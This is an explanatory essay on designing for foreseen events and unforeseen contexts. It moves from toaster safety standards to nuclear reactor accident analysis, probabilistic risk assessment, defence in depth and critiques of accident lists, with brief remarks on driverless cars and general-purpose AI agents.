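# Designing for foreseen events and for unforeseen contexts: safety engineering from reactors to autonomous systems

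## What it means to design for foreseen events

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. Engineers usually work out in advance what could go wrong with a machine, then design it so that none of those events ends in serious harm. This method protects against an event only if somebody thought of it. That drawback is small for a machine that does one job in one place, but it grows when a machine acts in many places, including some its designers never considered.

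*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) uses a reactor and a toaster to illustrate the difference between foreseen events and unforeseen contexts. People who build a nuclear reactor envision specific events, such as a valve failing, a computer failing or the core heating up, and engineer the reactor so that these events do not become catastrophic. The designer of a toaster likewise envisions bread and how it reacts to a heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, and nothing in the toaster represents it, so if someone puts cloth in the slot, the toaster heats it as it would heat bread, and the cloth may catch fire. An engineer who looked only for broken parts would miss this accident, because the toaster is working exactly as intended in a setting that nobody envisioned.

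Makers of real toasters foresee fire. The American safety standard for such appliances, UL 1026, requires an automatic toaster to have a second control that cuts the power if the main control fails. The details come from Intertek's *SUN*, the testing company's notice of changes that took effect in 2017. No single fault may disable both controls, and the second must have its own switch contacts and act no more than 30 seconds after the longest time the toaster can normally stay on. Testers find that time by setting three toasters to maximum darkness, adding any defrosting function, filling them with slices of white bread of about 25 grams each and timing one cycle. A maker may omit the second control only if the bread does not ignite in 30 minutes with every cut-off disabled.

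Intertek tested six toasters for Britain's Electrical Safety Council and reported the results in *Toasters* (2008). One failed because a probe could touch live parts, but all six passed a test with a jammed ejector, a fault that holds bread against the heat. Intertek still advised owners that bread may jam and burn, and that they should keep toasters away from curtains and kitchen cupboards.

These precautions also help with the cloth. A timed cut-off works whatever is in the slot, and a toaster that stands clear of the curtains is less likely to set fire to the kitchen, whether it holds bread or cloth. But the testers set the time using white bread, and their test didn't measure how soon cloth ignites. Protection against a listed event often gives some protection against an unlisted one, but nobody has measured how much.

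### The basic terms

Electropedia, an international dictionary of electrical terms, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013). The live wires of a toaster are a hazard even if nobody ever touches them. Before anyone uses a system, engineers do a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways it could cause harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines the related term risk analysis as the "systematic use of available information" to identify hazards and estimate risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

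Any such search is limited to "available information", and ISO/IEC's explanation of the word "safe" reflects that limit. It says the word means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and that the public often misunderstands it to mean protected from all hazards. The guide advises drafters to avoid the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

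A foreseen event is one that the designers identified in their hazard analysis. The nuclear industry uses the more specific term "initiating event" for the first fault or disturbance in a possible accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "postulated initiating event" when designers consider such an event before it has happened. The search for these events is a formal step in licensing, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has drafted a guide to it, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2024).

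Foreseen events include what people do with a product. ISO/IEC defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and the elderly. Putting a knife in a toaster's bread slot is an example. No designer intends it, but Intertek's advice to British owners mentions it. Putting a tea towel in the slot is arguably another example.

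Designers may also foresee an event and decide to do nothing about it. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020), a paper on design principles for autonomous systems, observes that developers sometimes leave out less likely events to save time and money, and rely on other help, such as people who happen to be nearby. An accident that follows from such a choice results from a judgement about likelihood, so it is misleading to call it unforeseen, although companies and the press may well do so.

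An unforeseen context is a setting or combination of conditions that the designers did not consider when they specified and tested the system. The standard example is a cloth in a toaster, where the danger comes from the cloth rather than from a fault in the toaster.

A fallback is what a system does when it cannot carry on safely, such as stopping or asking a person for help. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a shared vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as the response to a relevant system failure or to the vehicle leaving the conditions its makers designed it for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". FAME treats driving and fallback as separate functions, so a system that can do all the driving may still be unable to bring the car to safety when something fails.

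Fallbacks are appealing largely because they need not depend on the cause of the trouble. Marron and colleagues propose general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Under this rule, a car on a motorway would reduce speed, and a delivery vehicle on a factory floor would stop at once. But something has to trigger the rule. A toaster has a timer but cannot detect cloth, so its only fallback is to switch off when the time runs out, whether or not the cloth has already caught fire.

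### Three things that "unforeseen" can mean

Engineers, lawyers and journalists use "unforeseen" for at least three situations that need different remedies. Each can be illustrated with the toaster.

A hazard analysis may omit a whole kind of situation. One with entries for bread, crumbs and knives but none for textiles, for example, would miss hazards involving cloth. Marron and colleagues give the more dramatic example of motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave on the road, turned round and drove away. If somebody thinks of the missing kind of situation, a designer can close the gap by adding an entry.

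The designers may instead have listed a kind of situation but missed one of the forms it takes. Toaster pastries and sliced bread are both food for heating, but a test with white bread is little help in predicting how a pastry will behave at the darkest setting. The American standard accounts for this difference by requiring makers to instruct owners to use the lightest setting for pastries. A designer thinking only of bread would have listed "food", tested the toaster with bread and considered the matter closed. This gap is harder to notice than a missing entry because the list looks complete.

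Marron and colleagues offer a formal definition close to these two meanings. An object, event or state is unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of its class, or if it has one but cannot connect the particular thing with it while running. They add that software that can record only members of known classes is liable to misclassify a strange object or drop it altogether. Their definition concerns what the system contains rather than what its designers thought of, so something the designers foresaw can still be unexpected for the system. For example, engineers may have considered pedestrians in fancy dress at length but not built the camera system well enough to recognise one.

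Lastly, a list may include every condition but miss a dangerous combination of them. In 1998 the staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission filed a complaint about a Black & Decker toaster that hung under a kitchen cabinet. When a cycle ended, the glass door opened automatically and the rack slid out with the food. The staff alleged that if the food had caught fire, this movement released the flames. They also alleged that the design itself caused food to ignite, and they considered the company's own recall inadequate. A list could easily include the door opening as a convenience and burning food as a familiar hazard, yet miss the alleged danger of the two happening together.

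Engineers can list individual conditions, but the possible combinations soon become too numerous to examine. If they identify twenty conditions, each either present or absent, a patient team could consider all 190 pairs, but not all 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Marron and colleagues say that even the most sophisticated testing tools cannot analyse the exponentially many cases that arise in the rich environments where autonomous systems operate.

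The boundaries between the three meanings depend on how specific the entries on the designers' list are. If the list includes "foreign object in the slot", the cloth counts as an unlisted form of a listed kind of event. Broader entries cover more situations but give less guidance on what to build, and an entry that read "something unexpected happens" would cover every situation but give no guidance. Anyone who claims that an accident was or was not foreseen therefore has to specify the level of detail the designers used.

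### Four machines compared

How much these gaps matter depends on how fixed the machine's task is, how closed its setting is, and how many different actions it can take.

| Machine | Task | Setting | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Fixed: heat bread for a set time | Nearly closed: a slot and the worktop around it | Heat, stop, eject |
| Nuclear reactor | Fixed: produce heat at a controlled rate | Mostly closed: a guarded plant that earthquakes, floods and human error can still reach | Many, but engineers can enumerate them: valves, pumps, control rods |
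| Driverless car | Fixed in kind: drive to a destination | Open: public roads, within limits that the makers state | Few controls, in endless sequences |
| General-purpose AI agent | Open: whatever the user asks for | Open: any setting that its tools can reach | Very many: whatever text, code and tools allow |

A reactor is less isolated from its surroundings than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's phrase about events "inside it" suggests. The IAEA's glossary lists natural events among the causes of postulated initiating events, along with equipment failures and operator errors both within and outside the facility. But a plant stays in one place, so its builders can study the ground under it and control who enters.

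A driverless car has a definable task. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, quotes the usual definition of the "dynamic driving task": all of the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to operate a vehicle in road traffic. This excludes strategic functions. The controls are few, and Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, gives steering, accelerating, decelerating, lighting and signalling as examples. The makers cannot control the street conditions the car will meet, but they can partly limit them by stating an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed the car.

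A general-purpose AI agent is a program that acts through software tools and that people can use for many tasks, including some its makers did not list. It is at the open end of all three scales. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain generality with animals: a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, while a human who watches them can learn to do both. A designer who does not know which tasks the agent will be given has no obvious place to begin a hazard analysis.

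The scales indicate how much of a machine's future its designers can write down beforehand, not how complex or dangerous it is. A reactor is extremely complicated and can do far more damage than a car, yet it sits closer to the toaster. How much designers can write down also shapes the evidence that officials ask for. UL 1026 can specify the bread, the number of toasters and the permitted seconds. The United Nations' draft regulation on automated driving, by contrast, relies less on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for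 a stated use in a stated setting. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026, as UN News (2026) reported, but they are not yet binding. The notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object, and more than one-fifth of them must object to block adoption.

### Five positions and three questions

Engineers and theorists disagree about how far design for foreseen events can stretch along these scales. Their views fall into five positions:

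1. Classical nuclear design holds that engineers can list the accidents that matter and build the plant to withstand each of them, with several layers of protection in case one fails.
2. Critics of that approach hold that no list is complete for a complex system, and that serious accidents will come from events and interactions outside it.
3. The approach of driverless-car developers and their regulators is to limit where the machine may operate, give it a fallback for trouble, and argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.
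4. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that for a general AI system one must verify what the system is trying to do, because nobody can verify its behaviour in every context.
5. Others hold that hazard analysis and safety cases, with suitable changes, can serve for general-purpose AI as well.

Part of this disagreement is over three factual questions. The first is whether testing can show that unforeseen failures are rare. If it can, an incomplete list is much less of a worry. The second is whether designers had foreseen the situations in which driverless cars have failed on public roads. The answer helps determine whether the remedy is longer lists or better handling of the events already on them. The third is whether systems that learn from data behave well in conditions unlike their training. A system that did so reliably could cope with settings that nobody had listed.

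## Designing a reactor against a list of accidents

A power reactor endangers people outside the site only if radioactive material escapes from the fuel and then from the building around it. Classical nuclear design therefore aims to keep the material in by controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel and confining whatever the fuel releases. Slides from an IAEA training course at Tokai University (2024) show these as the fundamental safety functions. An accident can harm the public only if at least one of them fails.

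Removing heat is usually the hard part. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 or 7% of full power, and a day later it is still around half a percent. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts at first and 15 a day later, enough to eventually melt the fuel if no water reaches it.

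### Listing the events and sorting them

Engineers begin with the initiating events. In the NRC guide to licensing events, they then trace the sequences that could follow from each one and identify the events that will inform the design and the licence. According to an earlier NRC draft, the set of events must cover every source of radiation at the plant, all internal and external hazards, and all operating states. The analysis must therefore include the spent-fuel pool and the reactor while it is open for refuelling.

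No procedure can prove that a list of accidents is complete, but nuclear engineers have a good way to organise one. They group events by their effect on the plant instead of by their cause. The examples in an IAEA technical document fall under seven headings: increased heat removal, decreased heat removal, decreased coolant flow, abnormal power or power distribution in the core, increased coolant, decreased coolant, and leaks of radioactive material from another part of the plant.

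Countless events can disturb a reactor, but they can upset the balance of heat, water and neutrons in its core in only a limited number of ways. In 2011 jellyfish clogged the seawater intakes at Torness in Scotland, and the operators shut down both reactors. Analysts don't need an entry for jellyfish if they have already worked out what happens when cooling water fails for any reason. Analyzing effects rather than causes is probably the best answer nuclear engineers have to the charge that their lists are incomplete. It holds as long as the unlisted cause does not also disable the equipment that the analysis relied on.

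The next step is to sort the events, mainly by how often engineers expect them. The IAEA document gives these indicative figures for each reactor:

| Plant state | Expected frequency | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Routine | Start-up, full power, refuelling |
| Anticipated operational occurrences | More than once in 100 years | A pump stops, the turbine trips, the grid supply fails |
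| Design-basis accidents | Once in 100 to once in a million years | A steam pipe breaks, a control rod shoots out of the core, a coolant pipe breaks |
| Design extension conditions without significant fuel damage | Once in 10,000 to once in a million years | Several safety systems fail together, but the fuel survives |
| Design extension conditions with core melting | Less than once in a million years | Cooling fails for long enough to melt fuel |

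The bands overlap, and the IAEA treats their boundaries as rough guides. For example, engineers traditionally count the break of a large coolant pipe as a design-basis accident, even though its expected frequency may be below the band for such accidents.

An event's category determines how strictly engineers analyse it. For a design-basis accident, they must use deliberately pessimistic methods to show that the plant keeps any release of radioactivity within acceptable limits. For design extension conditions, which the IAEA added to its requirements in 2012, they may use best estimates. Many of these conditions used to be called beyond-design-basis accidents. The NRC's glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies that term to possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely.

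American applicants have traditionally taken their design-basis events from a standard catalogue in the NRC's review plan. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would formally define the event categories, and draft guidance would set frequency thresholds for them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the agency's expert advisers, describes these thresholds. An initiating event expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would count as a design-basis event. Engineers could use realistic assumptions to analyse events expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million reactor-years, and could leave out anything rarer unless it was named in another regulation. Because the frequencies are uncertain,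 they would compare the upper end of the 95% confidence range with the threshold.

These cut-offs matter because design-basis events determine which equipment has to meet the strictest quality requirements. The rule is still a proposal. The commission's chairman hoped to have a final version for review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to the trade-press report *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* in POWER.

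### One broken pipe

The sudden break of a large coolant pipe shows how engineers treat a listed accident. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, the coolant is water at more than 300 °C and about 150 times atmospheric pressure. When the pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam and most of it escapes into the containment building in about half a minute. Losing the water stops the chain reaction, which needs water to slow its neutrons, but the fuel continues to produce decay heat.

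Emergency cooling then starts in stages. Tanks of borated water under gas pressure empty into the reactor without electricity once the reactor's pressure has dropped far enough. Electric pumps then take over, first drawing from a storage tank and later recirculating the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. Meanwhile, part of the core is short of water, and the cladding, the thin zirconium alloy tube around the fuel, gets very hot.

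The American rule for this accident dates from 1974 and appears in the government's online code as eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. It covers breaks of every size up to a complete severance of the largest pipe, with coolant pouring from both ends. The owner has to calculate that the plant will stay within five limits:

- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
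- Oxidation nowhere consumes more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
- The reaction between cladding and water or steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling continues for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The temperature and oxidation limits exist mainly to protect the shape of the core. Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat, which speeds up the reaction. Oxygen also makes the metal brittle, so the tubes could shatter when cold water reaches them, and a heap of fragments is much harder to cool than intact rods. Regulators set radiation dose limits separately from these five limits, as slides from a later course at Tokai University (2025) explain. A plant that exceeded 2,200 °F would still have its containment between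 the fuel and the public.

Engineers cannot break the main pipe of a working plant as a test, so they calculate what would happen. In what the IAEA calls deterministic safety analysis, the analyst assumes that the accident occurs and shows that the plant meets the limits with adequate margins. The American rule allows two methods. The first is to use a list of prescribed assumptions, most of them pessimistic. Under these assumptions, the reactor is running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe breaks, its fuel gives off 20% more decay heat than a 1971 standard predicts, and the cladding oxidises at a rate that two chemists published in 1962. The second is to model the accident realistically, estimate the uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits.

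The analyst must also assume that something else fails, because the NRC's General Design Criteria require emergency cooling to work after any single further failure, even without power from the grid. A typical calculation therefore assumes that the pipe breaks, the grid supply fails and one of two emergency diesel generators does not start. Half of the emergency pumps are then out of action, and the other half must provide enough cooling. This single-failure rule is why nuclear plants have at least two of nearly everything important. The criteria count several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure, so designers may not run both sets of pumps from one switchboard.

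The rule requires calculations for enough break sizes and locations to give assurance that the most severe breaks are among them. If the plant survives those, it should survive the milder ones too. One entry on the list therefore covers a continuous range of accidents, including many that no one has considered individually. Finding the worst break takes some care, because it isn't always the biggest. In the calculations for Palo Verde in Arizona, the break that came closest to the oxidation limit had its outflow set at 0.8 of the maximum. The calculated peak temperature was 2,110 °F, which is 90 °F below the temperature limit, but most of the safety margin lies in the pessimistic assumptions used to calculate it.

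Experiments give these calculations some support. From 1978, researchers in Idaho ran pipe-break tests on a small, purpose-built reactor called the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility. In the first large-break test with nuclear fuel, the cladding temperature stayed far below the licensing limit. Owners must also keep their models under review. If changes and errors in a model add up to more than 50 °F in the calculated peak temperature, they must tell the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

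The limits are not fully settled, even after half a century of use. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, another proposed rule, reports that researchers have found new ways for cladding to become brittle in this accident, so engineers can foresee an event and still be surprised by how the metal behaves in it. In 2009 a petitioner, Mark Leyse, argued that 2,200 °F was too lenient, according to the NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95*. A later petition, which the NRC opened for comment in 2022, asked it to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on something else. The agency refused in July 2025, according to PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025).

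### Layers of protection

Emergency cooling is only one part of defence in depth, in which nuclear designers provide several successive levels of protection so that each can make up for a failure of the one before. IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) includes organisational and human failures among those the levels must correct or compensate for. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) lists five levels, all of which apply to the broken pipe.

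Good steel, careful welding and regular inspection make a pipe break unlikely. If a crack forms, instruments may detect the leak in time for operators to shut down the reactor before the pipe breaks. Emergency cooling deals with a complete break. If that fails too, staff use severe-accident measures, such as extra pumps, to try to limit damage to the core and keep the containment intact. The final level is the emergency response outside the plant, which can include evacuation. According to IAEA workshop slides (2011), people would be harmed only if every layer failed or something bypassed the layers.

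This arrangement makes the plant less dependent on the list. Containment designers assume that fuel has released radioactive material into the building, without needing to know how, so the containment is also a barrier to material released in an accident that nobody listed.

The weak point is that one cause can defeat several levels at once. The IAEA document calls dependent failures the most plausible reason for losing a safety function and singles out common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections. Loss of electricity is an obvious candidate, since pumps, valves and instruments at several levels need it. Analysts call the loss of both the grid supply and the emergency generators a station blackout. The single-failure rule does not cover a blackout if the generators fail separately, because that takes two failures. American regulators added a specific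 rule for blackouts after operating experience showed that the risk was real.

### Estimating how often the protections fail

Deterministic analysis shows whether a plant can survive each accident on the list, but not how often something worse will happen or which weakness contributes most to that risk. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate both.

An analyst takes an initiating event and draws an event tree, which branches wherever a protection either works or fails. For the broken pipe, a simple tree has four branching points: whether there is electric power, whether emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters remove radioactive material from the air in the containment, and whether the containment holds. That gives 16 paths, though some drop out because the pumps cannot run without power. The frequency of a path in which protections A, B and C all fail is

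frequency of the initiating event × P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B have failed).

The conditions are important. Anyone who ignores them and multiplies the plain failure rates assumes that the protections fail independently.

To find the probability at each branch, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the smaller faults that could produce it. "No emergency power" requires generator A and generator B to fail, so those faults meet at an AND gate. Generator A fails if its starter jams, its fuel runs out, or its circuit breaker stays open, so those faults meet at an OR gate. Operating records supply many of the numbers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023), for example, updates the rates of initiating events at American plants.

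The first full-scale application to nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, 1975). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people, who examined two plants in detail. Surry, in Virginia, had pressurised water reactors, and Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, had boiling water reactors. The team built event trees for pipe breaks and other disturbances, used fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail, and modelled how the weather would carry any release to people nearby. They then extended the results to 100 reactors.

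Their central estimate was that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They calculated that most melted cores would do little harm outside the plant, because the containment would hold back or delay most of the release. They put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more prompt deaths at about one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many people.

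The ranking of the accidents has held up better than the comparison with meteorites. The large pipe break, on which designers and regulators had spent much effort, contributed little to the total. Small breaks, ordinary disturbances followed by further failures, and human error contributed much more. Deterministic analysis could not have shown this, because it does not account for how often each accident happens. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method but could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and said that the study had understated its uncertainty.

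#### Two diesel generators

An illustrative calculation shows how much can depend on one assumption about shared causes. Suppose a plant loses its grid supply 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the emergency equipment, and each fails on 3% of the occasions when the plant needs it. If they fail independently, the frequency of a station blackout is

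0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000045 per year,

or 4.5 in 100,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of generator failures have a cause that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel from the same delivery or a flood in the rooms where they stand, as at Fukushima in 2011. Each generator still fails 3% of the time. But 0.15% is now shared and only 2.85% is independent, so the frequency becomes

0.05 × (0.0285 × 0.0285 + 0.0015) = 0.000116 per year,

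or about 12 in 100,000 years. Shared causes account for one in twenty of each generator's failures and for nearly two-thirds of the blackouts.

Adding a third generator of the same kind cuts the frequency from 4.5 to about 0.14 in 100,000 years if failures are independent, but only from about 12 to about 8 if the shared causes disable all three machines. The owner would do better to buy a different kind of power source and put it in a different building.

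Engineers also have to estimate the 5% from records of past failures, which are sparse because good plants seldom lose two generators together. A shared fraction of 1% would give about 6 blackouts in 100,000 years, and 10% would give about 19. WASH-1400 sometimes handled sparse data by taking the geometric mean of the estimates for complete independence and complete dependence, which for these generators gives about 26 blackouts over the same period.

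A reactor can get through a blackout without its core melting. Many plants have batteries and a pump that runs on the reactor's steam, and the American rule requires a plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and recover from it. A fuller event tree would therefore include a branch for whether the staff restore power before the batteries run down.

#### How regulators use the numbers

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes how the NRC came to use public health objectives and, for water-cooled reactors, surrogate measures such as the frequency of core damage. In American licensing, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has mostly supplemented deterministic analysis. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA has a central role in Part 53, a voluntary licensing route the NRC approved in March 2026,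 where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment.

The July 2026 proposal would also let owners of existing plants use PRA to show that a modification needs no prior approval. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists the conditions, including a total core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. If every blackout in the diesel example led to core damage, the plant would meet that condition if the diesel failures were independent, but not if 5% of them were shared. The case is exaggerated, but it illustrates why the committee worries about the quality of the risk assessments behind such decisions.

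### Why the method suits a reactor

A reactor has one task, and the physics that governs it is well understood. Engineers can work out how fast fuel heats up without water, measure how zirconium reacts with steam, and check their models on test rigs. When they are unsure about a quantity, they usually know which direction is dangerous, so they can assume more decay heat or less water and be confident of erring on the safe side. Engineers find it much harder to make pessimistic assumptions about an autonomous vehicle, because braking early may be safe or may cause a rear-end collision.

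A reactor also contains a known mass of fuel, volume of coolant and quantity of zirconium that can react. An engineer sizing a containment can therefore calculate the pressure if all the coolant turns to steam, whichever pipe has broken. Such upper bounds greatly reduce the need for a complete list of accidents.

The plant also stays on one guarded site, and its equipment has a fixed set of actions. Wahlström's *Safety Principles and I&C Design* describes two tasks for a plant's instrumentation and control systems: keeping the plant in a safe region and steering it back if it leaves. The systems open valves, start pumps and drop control rods when measurements cross set values. Designers can analyse each of these actions, including what happens if a pump starts at the wrong moment. Human operators, however, can do things that no designer expected, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979 when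 they cut back the emergency cooling.

Experience with similar machines matters too. The NRC acknowledges that its standard catalogue of events worked for large water-cooled reactors but may be of limited use for other designs. Two of the best-known additions to American requirements, the rules on station blackout and on reactors that fail to shut down when they should, came from operating experience and risk studies after the original list of design-basis events was in use. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out that both rules reflect the weaknesses of water-cooled reactors, and that analysing the same events may be necessary but not sufficient for designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history. A good list therefore depends partly on engineers having had decades to find what they had left out, as well as on the reactor's fixed task and closed setting.

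### Protection against events that nobody listed

Some safety measures in a nuclear plant protect against events that its designers never thought of. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that these practices make more sense if one distinguishes risk from uncertainty. In decision theory, risk means that the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as in roulette. Uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown or too imprecise to use, and sometimes that the possible outcomes are unknown as well.

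**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of guarding against it. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of using fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. Similarly, a water-cooled reactor can be designed so that the chain reaction weakens when the water boils away, whatever the cause. Because this protection depends on a law of physics, it needs no sensor to detect the event and no pump to respond to it. In the Chernobyl reactor, under some conditions, boiling strengthened the chain reaction.

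**Safety reserves** are strength or capacity beyond what the expected load requires. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load its designers expect. Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on the first two. The others concern mistakes in the calculation or the thinking behind it, and it is hard to see how a calculation could include the probability of its own error. The new ways cladding becomes brittle are an example of imperfect theory, and the gap between the calculated temperature and the likely one gives some protection against them.

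**Safe fail** means that a system fails harmlessly. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and if the current stops for any reason, the rods drop. Hansson's own examples are the safety valve on a boiler and the dead man's handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. The handle also works if the driver has fainted or left the cab, because the train stops whenever no one is holding it.

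**Procedural safeguards**, such as training and written instructions, depend more on the list of accidents. Instructions for a pipe break are of little use in other accidents, although more general instructions, such as to keep the core under water, can help in many.

All of these have limits. A reserve helps only against the kind of stress it covers, so a containment that can hold twice the expected pressure is no use if the radioactive steam leaves through an open valve. Designers also have to watch for what the IAEA calls cliff-edge effects, where a small worsening of conditions causes a sudden jump in the damage. For example, if a sea wall is one metre higher than the expected flood, a flood two metres higher than expected may submerge every pump behind it.

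Margins and extra barriers also cost money, and PRA can make them look unnecessary. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. According to a risk assessment, the boat is extremely unlikely to sink, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result could be disastrous. He applies the same reasoning to nuclear waste. Sweden plans to put the waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. By the usual standards of PRA, not all of these barriers would be necessary, but the clay is there partly in case the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations.

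His argument doesn't say when to stop adding protection. If a calculation may always be wrong, there is always a case for another safeguard, even though the money might save more lives elsewhere. American regulators are moving in the other direction. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the July proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal but warns the agency not to introduce new vulnerabilities, and it wants separate assessments of defence in depth for new kinds of reactor. Deciding which conservatism is unnecessary is hardest for those designs, because a margin that looks excessive for every listed accident may be the only protection against an unlisted one.

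## The argument that no list of accidents is complete

Several scholars of accidents think engineers cannot list everything that matters, even for a familiar reactor with one task and one site. They give different reasons and disagree about what to do instead.

### Four explanations of what lists miss

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, then broadened its argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so cancelling one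 course rarely disrupts the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that small failures in such a system would sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody expected. He called this a "normal accident" because it follows from the system's structure, even if such accidents are rare.

Longer lists do little to prevent such accidents, since nobody can examine every combination of a reactor's thousands of parts. Perrow added that safety devices are parts too, so each new one creates new interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power. But his theory is hard to test, because he offered no way to measure complexity or coupling, and the prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is consistent with almost any accident record.

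Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist, was more concerned with how to use limited money and attention. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. He favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. Where they can't, he thought, precautions against the wrong dangers use up resources that people will need for the real one. He and Elizabeth Nichols argued that extra safety equipment and rules could even make a nuclear plant more dangerous by complicating it and distracting the staff. But Wildavsky expected people to build resilience largely through trial and error, which makes reactors an awkward case because no country wants to learn about containment buildings from accidents.

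Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks better analysis can prevent many of the accidents that Perrow considered inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she criticizes engineers for looking for parts that fail, because an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in its legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. On this explanation, no part had failed. Leveson argues that safety depends on people and devices keeping a system within certain limits, and that accidents happen when this control is inadequate.

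John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, describes a problem that would remain even if engineers could analyse every combination. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011) he calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because engineers had good reason to believe something that turned out to be false. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. The designers expected any tear to stop at reinforcing straps and release the air pressure through a small flap, but many tiny fatigue cracks joined up and ran past the straps.

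The official investigators put more of the blame on the airline, whose inspectors had missed the damage. But Downer's argument doesn't depend on that case. Engineers can test their theories against only limited evidence, so some of the beliefs behind any list of possible accidents are probably wrong. He expects epistemic accidents to be most common in novel designs, and he thinks engineers learn more from them than from Perrow's chance combinations of failures.

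### Three Mile Island, 1979

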